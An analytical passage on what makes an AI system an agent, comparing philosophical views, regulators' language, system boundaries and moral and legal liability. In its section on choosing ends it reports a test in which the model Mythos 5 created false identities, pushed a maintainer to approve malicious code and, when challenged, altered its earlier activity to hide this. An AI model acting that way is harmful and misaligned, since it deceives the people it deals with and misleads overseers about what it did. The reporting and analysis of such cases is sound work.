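An attribution view explains well why few people treat thermostats as agents, some treat chat models and travel programs as agents, and courts routinely treat companies as agents. It has trouble with systems that nobody notices. If a program secretly buys every seat on a flight, it chooses, acts and adjusts before anyone has attributed agency to it. Superficial features such as physical appearance also strongly influence popular attributions, which Dung gives as a reason to set them aside. The features that Chan and colleagues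 describe would matter for safety even if everyone stopped calling them agency.

The table applies each view to the four cases. Several of the entries are inferences from the general view.

| View | Thermostat | Chat model | Travel program | Company | Are the three components enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | No, unless its stored values count as beliefs and desires | Disputed | No, the system's own mental states must cause its actions |
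| Functional | Borderline | Minimal at most | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they serve a goal |
| Enactive | No | No | No | Debatable | No, the system must also maintain itself and set its own norms |
| Intentional stance | Yes, in a thin sense | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they make treating it as an agent useful for prediction |
| Frame-dependent | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Only relative to a frame |
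| Attribution | Rarely | For some people | For some people | Yes, in law | No, people must treat the system as an agent |

### Must an agent choose its own ends?

The user gives the travel program its goal, and the program chooses only the means. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they can act only within rigid, pre-programmed objectives.

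People's goals have outside causes too. Nobody chooses to need food, and an employee who works toward an employer's target is still an agent. List compares an AI system's designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but do not perform their adult children's actions.

Requiring an agent to choose all its goals also leads to an infinite regress. To choose between two goals, the agent needs a standard for comparing them, and that standard is itself a kind of goal. If it had to choose the standard too, it would need another standard, and so on. Every agent must therefore start with some goals that it did not choose.

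The objection is stronger if it is about revising goals. An adult can reconsider what her parents taught her, but the travel program cannot decide that its user should travel less. Dung captures this difference without denying that the program is an agent. He holds that a highly autonomous system can develop goals its designer did not intentionally give it, as cats do when they acquire new preferences.

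A system that chooses only the means to its goal can still have a lot of influence. Fourie cites a report from the UK's AI Security Institute about a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. While pursuing its assigned goal, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created false identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie treats the case as anecdotal evidence that AI systems adopt intermediate goals nobody programmed. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the choice of means affected people's judgments more than the choice of goal did.

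### Too many agents

The three components exclude an ordinary thermostat because it has no options. But suppose an engineer connects one to both a gas boiler and a heat pump. When the room is cold, the thermostat compares the cost of heat from each, switches on the cheaper one, and checks the temperature again ten minutes later. It now uses a standard to choose between options, carries out the choice, and uses feedback. Anyone who thinks this device is not an agent must therefore think the three components are not enough.

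One response is to accept that simple devices are agents, as Franklin and Graesser did with the ordinary thermostat. Another is to add a requirement, but this can exclude too much. Longin argues that the standard view excludes every AI system and the enactive conditions include them all, so neither distinguishes a floor-cleaning robot from a more capable system. He proposes a scale with different criteria for different kinds of agency.

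If agency is a matter of degree, the line between agents and non-agents matters less. The improved thermostat would be an agent, but it would rank very low on the dimensions of agency. Dung also holds that one system has more agency overall than another only if it ranks at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Calling a system an agent then conveys little by itself, so a buyer or regulator would also need to know where it ranks on each dimension.

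### Whether human terms mislead regulators

"Deciding" and "planning" suggest a mind to most readers. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of eleven policy and legal frameworks, argues that such language directs regulators' attention to the wrong things. For example, the UK's data protection regulator warns that an agent's purposes may be "too wide". Osmond and Jego reply that an agent's purpose cannot widen independently of its programming, so if the agent reads personal data it does not need, the cause is a developer who gave it too much access.

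Osmond and Jego's advice to regulate permissions, tools and logs is useful, but their argument goes too far. Mythos 5's instructions and tools allowed many courses of action and did not determine that it would invent false identities. Someone trying to anticipate this behaviour would do better to ask what goal it served. Human terms are also hard to avoid. Their own proposed definition describes a system that "pursues defined goals" by "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

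A regulator can keep convenient words such as "decide" and define them by what the system does. If "decide" means selecting an available option by some standard, an inspector can check whether a program decides without taking a position on whether it has a mind. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) similarly suggests using "agentic" for particular properties of a system without calling the system an agent.

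### The model or the whole system

Osmond and Jego also object that regulators confuse a powerful model with an agent. In their view, even the most advanced model has no agency if it only generates text once, while a smaller, older model is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can change a database. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, makes the related argument that agency is distributed through the system rather than located in ChatGPT as a separate entity.

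The best boundary for the travel program encloses the smallest set of parts that together choose, act and adjust. This set includes the model and the harness, because neither can book a flight alone. It excludes the airline's website, which the program acts on. It includes the user if she must choose the flight or approve each payment, but not if she only makes the request.

The boundary may stay the same while the parts change. If the developer replaces the language model but keeps the harness, the stored preferences and the unfinished booking, the user will probably think she is using the same agent. A safety tester should treat it as a new agent, because the new model may make different decisions.

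Liability also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider develops a system and the deployer uses it. Osmond and Jego describe a deployer who takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The deployer has then added the ability to act to the provider's decision-making component. They argue that the Act gives no clear framework for dividing liability between the two.

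### Moral and legal agency

A system can be an agent without being a moral agent. A dog acts toward goals, but few people think it can judge whether its actions are right. According to List, anything fit to bear responsibility must be able to make moral judgments about its choices and respond to them, have access to the information it needs, and control what it does. Some companies may qualify because they have ethics committees and procedures for acting on the committees' judgments. A language model can write a sound moral argument, but to meet the first requirement it must also act on that argument.

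List is concerned with responsibility gaps, in which no party is fully responsible for a harm, although a person who did the same thing would have been. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law did not treat the company as responsible, and no individual bore an adequate share. An AI system could leave a similar gap if everyone involved in building and running it had taken reasonable care.

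Legal agency is a separate matter. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end them through one's actions. A newborn, for example, has legal personhood but cannot sign a contract. Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types.

| Type | Example | Status, according to Fourie |
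|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult responsible for a lie | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A company that owns property | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation blamed for a war | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people liable for reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A company with moral duties | Contested |
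| Individual, legal, non-human | An AI system liable for damage | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system to blame for damage | Controversial |

Fourie doubts that any AI technology meets the conditions for moral agency. Legal agency does not depend on these conditions, since companies have it even though philosophers still argue about their moral status. Legislators could in principle give an AI system legal agency too, and a 2017 European Parliament report suggested exploring the idea of "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they cause.

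List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if either the system or a legal representative is fit to bear responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. List also considers strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. If the travel program bought a ticket for the wrong day, the company operating it would owe the user her 300 euros, and no court would have to decide whether the program was an agent.
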